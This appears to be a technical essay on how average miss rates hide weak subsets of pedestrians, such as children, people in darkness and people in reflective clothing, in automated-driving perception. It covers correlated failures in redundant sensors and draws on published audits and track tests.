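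Distant pedestrians who cover only a few pixels are a weakness under any of the three accounts of coherence, even though people find them hard to see too. The difficulty does affect the remedy, since extra training cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded, and Abrecht and colleagues accept that some cases may be beyond a single type of sensor. It also makes the measurement less reliable because, as Gannamaneni and colleagues note, low resolution and distance cause mistakes in the metadata as well. The importance of the weakness for safety depends on whether the car needs to detect the person at that distance. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 27 metres to stop from 70 km/h and about 93 metres from 130 km/h, before any delay in reacting. A car on a motorway therefore needs to detect a child at 90 metres, whereas SMIRK does not.

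A slice of twelve images is harder to judge. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians overall but four of the twelve in this slice, or 33%. With so few images, the true miss rate could plausibly be anything from 10% to 65%. If the detector were no worse here than elsewhere, it would still miss four or more about 2.6% of the time. That would be moderately good evidence of a weakness if an engineer had suspected this slice in advance. But nine yes-or-no attributes, taken singly and in pairs, define 162 slices. If each had twelve images, about four slices would look this bad by chance. And if the twelve images are neighbouring frames of one video, they amount to little more than one observation.

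So the slice is only a suspected weakness, but it can still matter a great deal for safety. If the twelve images are the only ones of wheelchair users in the test set, the developers have no good evidence that the detector works for wheelchair users. That is a gap in the safety case even if the detector found all twelve.

Some errors are disagreements about labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested a general-purpose image classifier on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, where the right answer was always "person". It was correct 94.4% of the time, but wrong for 69% of women wearing hats. Many of the wrong answers in the data set were "artifact", probably because the network treated the hat as the main object. Its training labels had encouraged this, since similar pictures of people holding things could be labelled either way. Women wearing hats form a large, coherent slice on which the network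 does far worse than average, so this is a weakness for anyone who uses it to find people. It is much weaker evidence of a limit on what the network can see, because "artifact" is a correct label for a hat.

Label problems can also affect measured performance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a set of bone and joint X-rays in which the original labels marked only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal. The network scored 0.76 on that group and 0.91 overall. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave minor findings out of their reports, and think the gap in scores is unlikely to matter to patients.

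The same kind of mismatch can be harmless or fatal depending on how the car uses the label. Suppose a detector labels people on bicycles "riders" and the test set labels them "pedestrians". Every cyclist then counts as a miss. If the car brakes for both classes, the engineers should correct the test, but if it brakes only for pedestrians, the cyclist is in danger even though "rider" is a sensible label.

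## How an average hides a weak subset

SMIRK can miss almost 9% of the construction worker's close-range images and still have an average miss rate of 3.2%, because two thirds of the images in that range show the woman or the child, whom it rarely misses. Every overall miss rate works this way. Divide the pedestrians in a test set into *k* slices that do not overlap and together include everyone. If the first slice holds a share *p*₁ of the pedestrians and the detector misses a fraction *m*₁ of them, and so on for the others, the overall miss rate is

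*m* = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*m*ₖ

Statisticians call this a mixture.

### How bad a slice can be

No term in the sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. A slice with share *p* therefore has a miss rate of at most *m*/*p*, or 100% if that is lower. For small slices this is hardly a limit at all:

| Slice's share of the test set | Highest miss rate in the slice that a 2% average allows | Average that would guarantee at most 10% in the slice |
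|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 40% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 4% | 5% |

The last column shows how well the detector must perform overall for the average alone to protect a small group. If the group makes up 1% of the test set, the detector can miss at most one pedestrian in a thousand overall if the average is to guarantee that it finds at least nine in ten of the group.

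A hypothetical detector misses 2% of the pedestrians in its test set. People in dark clothes at night make up 1% of those pedestrians, and the detector misses 90% of them. They contribute 0.01 × 90% = 0.9 percentage points to the average miss rate. The other 99% of pedestrians contribute the remaining 1.1 points, so the detector misses about 1.1% of them. People in dark clothes at night therefore account for 45% of all misses, but if the detector handled them as well as everybody else, its average would improve only from 2% to about 1.1%.

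### A different mix of pedestrians

Suppose the developers recorded most of their test images by day, and in the traffic where the car actually drives, people in dark clothes at night are 5% of pedestrians. The network and its miss rate on each slice stay the same. The overall miss rate becomes

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 1.1% = 5.6%

which is nearly three times the tested figure, even if no kind of pedestrian is missing from the test set.

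Engineers need the miss rate of each slice to redo this sum for a new mix of traffic. From the average alone, they can calculate only a loose upper limit. If no kind of pedestrian is more than five times as common on the road as in the test set, the miss rate on the road can be at most five times the tested rate, which here gives a limit of 10%. They cannot calculate even that limit if the test set omits a kind of pedestrian found on the road. The imaginary detector would have scored better, with a miss rate of 1.1%, if the test set had contained no night images.

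### Five misses in a row

If every miss were independent of the others, the chance that the imaginary detector misses a pedestrian in five consecutive frames would be 0.02⁵, about 3 in a billion. But someone in dark clothes in one frame is still in dark clothes in the next. Now assume independence only within each slice, so that each new frame gives the detector a fresh 10% chance of finding a person in the weak slice and a fresh 98.9% chance of finding anyone else. The probability of five misses is then

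0.01 × 0.9⁵ + 0.99 × 0.011⁵ ≈ 0.6%

or almost two million times higher. Out of a million pedestrians, the detector would miss about 5,900 five times running, where full independence predicts that it would probably miss none. Nearly all of them belong to the weak slice. Waiting for more frames helps only slowly, because each one reduces the probability by a tenth. It takes 142 frames, nearly five seconds at 30 frames a second, to get back down to 3 in a billion.

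Even assuming that misses are independent within the slice is optimistic. The miss rate might be 90% because the detector misses nine people in ten in every frame and always finds the tenth. Five misses in a row would then have a probability of 0.9%, and so would five hundred. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of research on redundant software, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) see many reasons to expect failures on successive inputs to be correlated, but no simple way to estimate how strongly. The assumption can also be too pessimistic, because people move between slices. A pedestrian who walks under a street lamp leaves the weak slice, and the detector may find them in the next few frames. Testing against a requirement on short sequences, like SMIRK's for five frames, measures runs of misses directly, but still averages them over all pedestrians.

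### Two channels with the same weakness

Engineers often add a second channel, meaning another sensor or network with its own processing, and let the car react if either one detects something. Two independent channels that each miss 2% of pedestrians would both miss the same one 0.02² = 0.04% of the time. If they share the weak slice, and are independent only within slices, they both miss

0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.011² ≈ 0.8%

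The second channel is still worth having because it more than halves the overall miss rate, but it reduces the miss rate for people in dark clothes at night only from 90% to 81%.

Voting can make things worse for pedestrians in the weak slice. To avoid braking for one sensor's false alarm, a designer may add a third channel and require two of the three to agree. In the weak slice, where each channel misses 90% of pedestrians, the combined system misses 97%. The overall miss rate meanwhile falls from 2% to 1%, so a developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement.

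Assuming independence within the slice probably also makes the system look safer than it is. For software in general, Littlewood and colleagues expect failures to remain correlated inside each slice, because similar inputs pose similar problems to the people who design each version. They suggest that regulators use the sum over slices as a "claim limit", the best reliability that a developer may claim. For the two-channel car, the developer could then claim a joint miss rate no lower than 0.8%. The actual rate could be as high as 2% if both channels miss exactly the same people.

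### Why separately built versions fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks were used in cars. They hoped that versions of the same program written by separate teams, without communication between them, would fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues describe the best-known test, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. On average, groups of three versions using a majority vote were still about ten times as reliable as single versions, but some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

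Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why this should happen even when the teams really do work independently. They define the difficulty θ(*x*) of an input *x* as the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it. If two programs come independently from this population, both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this gives

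P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much θ varies between inputs. The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. For the imaginary detector, the first term is 0.04% and the variance adds 0.78 percentage points, which together make the 0.8% calculated above.

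Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Someone picks one of two conditions at random before both tosses. Each coin has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under the other. Each coin comes up tails half the time overall, but both come up tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. The excess comes entirely from the shared condition, since the coins do not influence each other.

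Inputs need not be very difficult to make majority voting much less effective than the independence formula predicts. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and even the hardest input causes only 10% of programs to fail. Majority voting among five versions then reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas the formula predicts a reduction of more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take seventeen versions, not five. Eckhardt and Lee chose these difficulties for illustration because they had no data on real ones. Their proof also applies to networks drawn independently from a population of possible training runs, as long as some images are harder than others for that population.

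The theorem is about the average pair of versions, and a particular pair can do better. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended it to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and diverse versions can in theory do better than independent ones.

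If the imaginary detector keeps its weak slice and the second channel has one of the same size and miss rate among completely different pedestrians, only 0.03% of pedestrians are missed by both channels. That is slightly less than the 0.04% for full independence. A safety argument that relies on a second channel therefore needs evidence about which pedestrians each channel misses. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation for a real system, and they wanted developers to measure the dependence between channels.

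### How much testing redundancy saves

Redundancy is attractive partly because directly proving that a perception system is safe takes an enormous amount of data. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated how much for Germany. In their best case:

1. Human drivers cause at most one death per 250 million kilometres. With one labelled frame every ten metres, that distance gives 25 billion frames.
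2. Even if nobody dies during the test, it has to cover three times the distance to give 95% confidence, which makes 75 billion.
3. People will expect machines to be at least ten times safer than human drivers, which makes 750 billion.
4. Other parts of the car also cause deaths, so perception may use up only half of the acceptable risk, which makes 1.5 trillion.

Labelling that many frames at the German minimum wage would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Gottschalk and colleagues say that several of the factors are guesses, and their worst case is 15,000 times larger. The conclusion that nobody can prove safety this way doesn't depend on exact values.

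With two fully independent subsystems, each able to detect road users on its own, the best case falls to 52 million frames, which is feasible. But if each subsystem fails with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the chance that both fail is approximately

ρ*p* + *p*²

For very small *p*, the first term dominates unless ρ is also tiny. A correlation of 0.01 raises the requirement back to 37 billion frames. Showing that the correlation is low enough to ignore takes about as much data as the direct test, so redundancy does not avoid the problem unless there is another good reason to believe the errors are independent. The two imaginary channels' errors have a correlation of 0.40 because the channels share a weak slice, even though their errors are otherwise independent.

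Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation between the errors of small networks that classify images of handwritten letters or low-resolution photographs of animals and vehicles. Pairs trained in the same way had correlations of 0.71 on letters and 0.73 on photographs. With different training data, architectures and starting weights, the correlations were still 0.58 and 0.65, and nearly all the reduction came from the different training data. Each letter network was wrong about 10% of the time, so at a correlation of 0.58 both were wrong on about 6.5% of images, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent. Training two networks to make different errors brought the correlation below 0.3 at the most extreme setting, but also cut their average accuracy from 91% to 72%.

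One of their tests bears on the assumption that errors are independent within slices. They sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were and found that errors were not independent inside the groups. For the most diverse pairs of networks, the correlation was about 0.25 in the most uncertain group and close to 1 in the most confident group, where the networks almost always made their mistakes on the same images. These groups are not slices that a person could name, but the result is a reason not to assume that dividing images by difficulty removes the dependence.

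Giving the networks different inputs reduced the correlation between their errors more than using different networks did. When five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, a crude stand-in for different sensors, the average correlation was about 0.25. All five were wrong on about 3% of digits, compared with about 0.1% if networks with the same individual accuracies had made errors independently. These are toy networks from 2021, so their correlations are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a modern car. Gottschalk and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

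### Shared failures in driving systems

More recent work on vehicles finds that sensors compensate for each other in some conditions and fail together in others. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined how sensor faults affect driving systems that combine cameras with lidar. A shifted or tilted camera rarely led to a safety violation, because the lidar data corrected for it, but the same fault in the lidar was among the most dangerous. Strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time, and safety violations became significantly more frequent. In the mixture formula, strong light is a weak slice that both channels share. The study tested disturbed sensors, so it does not show how often two working channels miss the same ordinary pedestrian.

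*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind a BMW system that drives the car in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If the sensors' failures are independent, the car fails to brake about once in 90,000 encounters. Without assuming independence, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops to show the same thing, so the assumption reduces the testing required by 99%.

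Werling and colleagues check that assumption. They point out that radar and lidar algorithms can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. They therefore estimate each sensor's performance separately for encounters with stationary objects, and they recommend splitting the data the same way for any other common cause engineers can identify. This applies the mixture formula in practice and is probably the best available remedy.

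Tests can miss a common cause of sensor failure that nobody has thought of. Suppose that an unsuspected condition makes all three of a car's sensors fail in one encounter in 2,000. There is a 61% chance that the condition never appears in 1,000 test encounters, yet it alone would make the car fail 45 times as often as predicted by a calculation that assumes the sensors fail independently.

A statistical model can allow for dependence without specifying its cause. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers should either verify that channels are independent or account for the dependence in their model. The paper mentions two models for sensor errors. The binomial model assumes independence and a fixed error probability, while the beta-binomial model lets the probability vary, which is the same idea as Eckhardt and Lee's varying difficulty.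 Engineers still have to estimate how much the probability varies for their own sensors.

### Weighting misses by harm

To estimate harm instead of misses, multiply each term of the mixture formula by the average harm *h* of a miss in that slice:

expected harm = *p*₁*m*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*m*ₖ*h*ₖ

Suppose that a miss in the dark does five times as much harm as any other, because cars go faster on unlit roads. If an ordinary miss does 1 unit of harm, people in dark clothes at night contribute 0.01 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.045 units, and everyone else contributes 0.011. The weak subset then accounts for 80% of the harm, compared with 45% of the misses.

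Multiplying the average miss rate by the average harm per pedestrian gives 0.021, but the correct total is 0.056. The difference is again a covariance, here between miss rate and harm. If the slice is 5% of real traffic, the total rises to 0.236, eleven times the 0.021 estimate. Weighting by harm can also make a weakness less important. If the slice consisted of distant pedestrians, and missing one did only a tenth of the usual harm, it would account for about 8% of the total despite its 90% miss rate.

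Werling and colleagues give reasons to expect missed detections and severe harm to occur together in real traffic. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so the car has less room to stop and needs more. Long trucks can be hard to track, and collisions with them are more severe. In their collision model, a two-tonne car travelling at 10 metres per second changes speed by 5 metres per second if it hits another two-tonne car, and by 9 if it hits a 20-tonne truck. They convert these speed changes into injury probabilities using models based on accident data, so the severity weights need not be guesses.

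### When the rest of the car catches the miss

Tracking, other sensors and cautious driving compensate for many of a detector's misses, so a calculation that leaves out these safeguards will overestimate the danger.

Tracking software, which links detections from frame to frame, can keep a pedestrian in the object database through several missed frames. This works well when people pass through a weak slice, for example when someone the car has already detected on the pavement walks behind a parked van. It doesn't help with a person the detector has not yet found. Pedestrians at the edge of SMIRK's picture are an intermediate case, because many will soon walk fully into view, but the car may have little time left by then.

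A second sensor catches what the first misses if their weak slices differ. Dark clothes at night are much harder for a camera to detect than for lidar, which provides its own light. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when sunlight blinds the camera and the radar keeps working. That assumption does not hold when software delays or corrupts the data before the system combines it, or when a calibration fault misaligns the sensors while each one still appears to work normally. For similar reasons, *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. The rule for combining the sensors also matters, since a system like SMIRK does not brake on radar evidence alone.

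Driving more slowly gives the detector more chances to find a pedestrian. Suppose it can detect people up to 30 metres away, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the car has 1.2 seconds before it must start braking, or 35 frames at 30 frames a second. At 30 km/h, it has three seconds, or 90 frames. If the detector misses people in the weak slice in 90% of frames, independently each time, the chance of missing someone in every frame falls from 2.5% to less than one in 10,000. But if it misses the same 90% of these people in every frame, slowing down does not help it find them, although a slower collision does less harm.

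The objection is therefore strongest where misses in the weak subset are brief, or where another sensor can act on its own. Caution also depends on detecting the conditions that call for it. A car can slow down for darkness and rain because it can measure both, but it cannot slow down for a person in unusual clothes if no part of the system has detected them.

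## Weak subsets measured in pedestrian detection

Researchers have measured weak subsets in real pedestrian detectors. They chose a property in advance, such as age, pose or clothing, and compared how often a system failed on pedestrians who differed in it. (Automated searches have found other weak subsets in driving data.) The evidence comes from street photographs, driving simulators and test tracks. Each setting has its own flaws, so a weakness that appears in several of them is more credible.

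### Children

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight published detectors on 8,311 photographs from car-mounted cameras. Four detect many kinds of object and four specialise in pedestrians. The photographs came from CityPersons, BDD100k, and the separate day and night sets of EuroCity Persons. Two people independently marked each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. The IoU threshold was the usual 0.5.

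| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | General | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
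| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average | | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

The average gap in miss rate between children and adults is 20.14 percentage points. Every detector missed children more often than adults in every data set, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set. These results are not fully independent, because all eight detectors were tested on the same 591 children, only 68 of them in the EuroCity night set.

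Children are a weak slice for all eight detectors under the 10-point margin, but only for the four general detectors under the 1.5 ratio. The two detectors that are best at finding adults miss children about five times as often as adults. This barely affects their overall scores because children make up only 2.9% of the people with age labels. Faster R-CNN's overall miss rate, for example, is 5.9%, compared with 5.2% for adults alone.

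Li and colleagues did not control for the size of the bounding boxes, which they think may explain the gap. Children tend to have smaller boxes, and so do the pedestrians the detectors miss. A 1.1-metre child at 20 metres is about as tall in pixels as a 1.75-metre adult at 32 metres. If size is the whole explanation, a detector would miss that adult just as often, and the weakness would be better described as affecting all pedestrians who appear small in the image. The child at 20 metres is in the same danger either way, but the remedy may differ. The 50-pixel minimum could also hide part of the problem, because it excludes children at distances where it still includes adults.

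As a check, Li and colleagues removed up to 80% of the adults at random, and the gap in miss rate between children and adults remained. This is weak support, since random removal should leave the adults' miss rate roughly unchanged. The check also can't show whether the detectors do badly on children because the training data included too few of them.

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had already found a gap in the same direction. He compared 33 older methods, only two of them deep networks, on 589 pedestrians in a public set of photographs, about 41 of whom were children. All of the 24 best methods missed children more often than they missed adults. On average, the miss rate for children was 1.4 times as high, or 7 percentage points higher. Brandão tested only people who were close and mostly unobstructed, which reduces the effect of size but does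 not remove it. He was the only annotator, and the photographs show urban scenes but not driving.

He also points out that the best detector in his comparison missed children almost twice as often as adults, yet found more children than the runner-up did. A developer who chose the detector with the smallest gap between the two miss rates could therefore protect fewer children.

### Position in a simulator

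Photographs of children and adults differ in many ways at once, but a simulator can change one property of a scene and keep the rest the same. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* summarises a 2021 study in which Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila did this with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They modified its code to record metadata for each scene as well as the image and its pixel labels, and trained a DeepLabv3+ segmentation network on the data. They then generated a series of images in which only the pedestrian's position changed, and measured the IoU at each position.

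As expected, the network did better on near pedestrians than on distant ones. But the results were not symmetric, so something other than distance also affected performance. According to the summary, a low score along one dimension may come from a combination of factors, such as location, contrast and occlusion. Later work on CARLA data tries to separate such causes by matching similar pedestrians.

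Part of the effect of distance comes from the IoU measure itself. If the network always misses the outermost layer of pixels in a rectangular figure, the IoU is 0.86 for a figure of 20 by 50 pixels but 0.40 for one of 4 by 10. A lower IoU at greater distance therefore does not necessarily mean that the network fails to detect the person. The distance-sensitive metric by Lyssenko and colleagues, also from 2021, addresses the harm of an error, not the effect of figure size on IoU.

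Simulators give the cleanest comparisons, but their pedestrians are computer-generated. DeepLabv3+ was trained on images from the CARLA simulator and tested on more of them, so the pattern may be different on real streets.

### Pose and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, examined properties that fairness audits normally leave out. They tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, almost ten times the number with age labels in Li and colleagues' study. Five of the detectors were pedestrian specialists, and the other three were versions of YOLOv12, two general-purpose and one with extra training on pedestrians.

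The data set records the positions of 17 body points, such as knees and wrists, whether each is visible, and which way the person is facing. Software turned these into simple categories. For example, it counted the legs as "aligned" if neither knee was bent by more than 12 degrees and the legs were close together, which usually means the person is standing still. The method can go wrong when a knee bends towards or away from the camera, because the recorded positions are two-dimensional.

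With boxes accepted at a confidence of 0.25 or more, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The main gaps were:

- 21.1 points when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 12.2 for a wrist, elbow or shoulder and 4.7 for an eye, ear or the nose
- 6.8 points between people with aligned legs and people whose legs were apart or bent, with aligned legs harder to detect
- 4.9 points between straight and bent elbows, with straight elbows harder
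- 6.3 points between people seen from the side and from behind, and 3.0 between the side and the front, with the side view harder both times

Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the tests on people taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total, and every gap stayed in the same direction. They call the influence of size negligible. The average gaps for pose changed by less than 1.5 points, but the gap between side and front views was only 3 points and changed by 1.2. The comparison does show that the gaps are not caused by a large number of small, distant people. The groups still differ in other ways. For example, people with hidden legs are often behind parked cars and in front of busier backgrounds.

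The scoring may also exaggerate the effect of hidden legs. If the true box covers the whole body and a detector draws a box around only the visible upper half, the IoU is at most 0.5, so the test may count a detection as a miss even though a car could use it. The results for the smaller YOLOv12 are consistent with this. The general-purpose version had a gap of about 33 points for hidden ankles, and extra training on pedestrians cut it to 21, perhaps partly by teaching the network to draw full-length boxes. But the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. At this confidence threshold, a developer who compared only the averages would have preferred the version with the larger weakness.

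Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the larger YOLOv12's overall miss rate from 5.5% to 51.3% and its gap for aligned legs from 4.6 to 15.7 points. A published gap therefore applies only to a particular detector at a particular threshold.

Pedestrians with a hidden ankle or knee count as a weak slice by both the 10-point margin and the 1.5 ratio. Slices based on leg position or viewing direction meet neither threshold, but the side view may still matter for safety because drivers usually see people crossing the road from the side.

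### Gender, skin tone and darkness

During the day, the eight detectors in the audit by Li and colleagues missed 17.2% of men and 17.3% of women. At night they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women, and the gap was significant for six of the eight. This gap is a reason to examine more closely how well detectors find women at night, but it is far smaller than the gap for children and too small to make women at night a weak slice under either rule.

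Darkness had a much larger effect than gender. The miss rate for adults doubled from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night, though some of this increase may have other causes, because the day and night photographs show different people in different places. For children, the miss rate rose from 41.3% to 63.2%. The gap between children and adults therefore grew by 3 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.7. Neither change is very certain, because the night rate for children is based on only 71 children.

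Small samples are an even bigger problem in the results for rain. The average gap between children and adults was almost the same in dry weather (21.3 points) and in rain (21.6 points). Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias a little, because the gap was no longer significant for three of the four pedestrian specialists. But the published miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which fits a sample of 20 children. With so few children, a large gap can easily fail a significance test.

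Li and colleagues used only BDD100k to test skin tone because the European data contained too few people with dark skin. The average miss rates were 30.2% for light-skinned and 29.7% for dark-skinned pedestrians. The gap was significant for three detectors, all of which missed light-skinned people more often. This conflicts with a 2019 study by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, which, according to Khoshkdahan and colleagues, found lower precision for people with darker skin in low light. The results are not exact opposites, because precision and miss rate are different measures, but together they don't support a general claim in either direction.

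Differences in labelling make audits hard to compare. *InsightBoard* (2026) describes a tool for monitoring such gaps while a network trains, and reports a test of it with YOLOX on BDD100k. Its pilot data include 6,293 adults, the same number as in the audit by Li and colleagues. But they also include 3,051 "young" people, while that audit counted 190 children, so "young" must cover many more people than "child". The skin tone of 64% of the people is unknown.

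A vehicle that detected all pedestrians equally well could still treat them unequally. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) examines how vehicles controlled by a language model decide whether to yield after detecting a pedestrian.

### Braking on a test track

The photographic audits used research detectors, many of which miss a third or more of all adults. Production cars combine their own detectors with tracking and sometimes radar, and a track test shows whether the whole system brakes. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes such tests at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The researchers drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk at night. They varied the dummy's clothes,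 the street lighting and the side it crossed from, and made up to three runs for each combination.

The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in only one of 53 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before impact, where 100% means that the car stopped in time. These are the results for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams:

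| Dummy's clothing | Honda, no street light | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, no street light | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |

Neither car slowed down at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. This failure is not visible in the Mazda's average speed reduction of 41% over all its runs. The jacket's effect on the Mazda also reversed with the light, which a test at one light level would have missed. On a dark road, the car braked harder for the jacket than for black clothes, but at 20 lux, the level that American federal guidance recommends for crosswalks, it braked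 harder for black clothes.

In IIHS's earlier night ratings, the CR-V had earned an "advanced" grade, the second-highest. IIHS's standard dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a car can do well in that test and still fail to react to pedestrians in other clothes. All three cars used cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the two cars that did not react to the strips had radar. Kidd and Spivey do not know why the strips caused trouble, but suggest that the systems may have detected separate segments instead of a human form.

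The strips were on black clothing, while real road workers wear them on fluorescent material. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring organisation, tested a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that meet the standard for such workers. Four cars each made five runs per condition at 40 km/h, with an adult dummy crossing the road. At night, without street lighting, the results were mixed:

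- The Honda Accord avoided the dummy in two runs with ordinary clothes and in none with high-visibility clothes, for which it never braked or even gave a warning.
- The Toyota Camry avoided it in all ten runs.
- The Chevrolet Malibu improved from one run to three with high-visibility clothes.
- The Tesla Model 3 improved from four to five.

Together, the four cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs with ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothes. The average rose slightly even though the Accord went from two successes in five runs to no response in any. If clothing made no difference to the Accord, this split would still occur by chance about 22% of the time, so its results alone are weak evidence. But the CR-V also did not slow for the reflective jacket in any run, which makes a real weakness in some Honda systems more likely. By day, the Accord stopped for both outfits every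 time.

AAA's results also suggest that a collision does not always mean a missed detection. In daylight, the Tesla issued a warning in all five runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes but never applied its emergency brakes. It avoided three collisions only because it slowed by itself when the driver released the accelerator, and it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h in the other two. The warnings came more than 20 metres before the dummy, so the car had probably detected it. A track test cannot show which part of a system failed without a record of the detector's output.

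The percentages of runs also don't predict accident rates, because Kidd and Spivey stopped testing a condition early when the car clearly responded or clearly failed, and the test grid gives unusual clothes the same weight as common ones. Crash records are better for that purpose. Earlier research that Kidd and Spivey cite found that emergency braking for pedestrians reduces police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but found no benefit at night on unlit roads, where pedestrians face the highest risk of death. Nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness.

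The same pattern appeared when IIHS began rating cars at night. According to *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 12 vehicles received either a basic rating or no credit, and eight of those had earned one of the top two grades in daylight. Newer cars do better, with 12 successes out of 20 in AAA's tests, compared with none out of 16 for earlier versions of the same models in 2019. Older crash statistics may therefore understate what current systems can do.

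### Which weaknesses recur

| Property | Street photographs | Simulated pedestrians | Production cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Miss rate for adults doubles | SMIRK operates only in daylight | No crash benefit on unlit roads; newer cars vary |
| Being a child | Missed more often by all eight recent detectors | SMIRK finds its one child in 99.4% of images within 80 m | Child dummy used only by day |
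| Road worker's or reflective clothing | Not labelled | SMIRK often rejects its construction worker | Severe for some cars, absent or reversed in others |
| Distance or small size | Missed pedestrians tend to have small boxes | IoU falls with distance in CARLA | Not varied separately |
| Hidden legs | Largest gap in the pose study | Not tested | Not varied separately |
| Gender | Small gap, mainly at night | SMIRK's detector finds its men and women equally often | Not tested |
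| Skin tone | Direction differs between studies | Not tested | Not tested |

Darkness is the best-supported weak subset, because the evidence for it comes from photographs, test tracks and crash records. These sources cover different systems and use different methods, so the flaws of any one method can't easily explain the result.

Unusual clothing also causes trouble for more than one system, but reflective clothing is not a weakness of pedestrian detection in general, because the Subaru and the Toyota handled it almost perfectly. SMIRK's trouble came from its anomaly check, and nobody has shown that anything similar happens in a Honda or a Mazda. A safety case would need a test of the particular car with the clothes people wear where it will drive.

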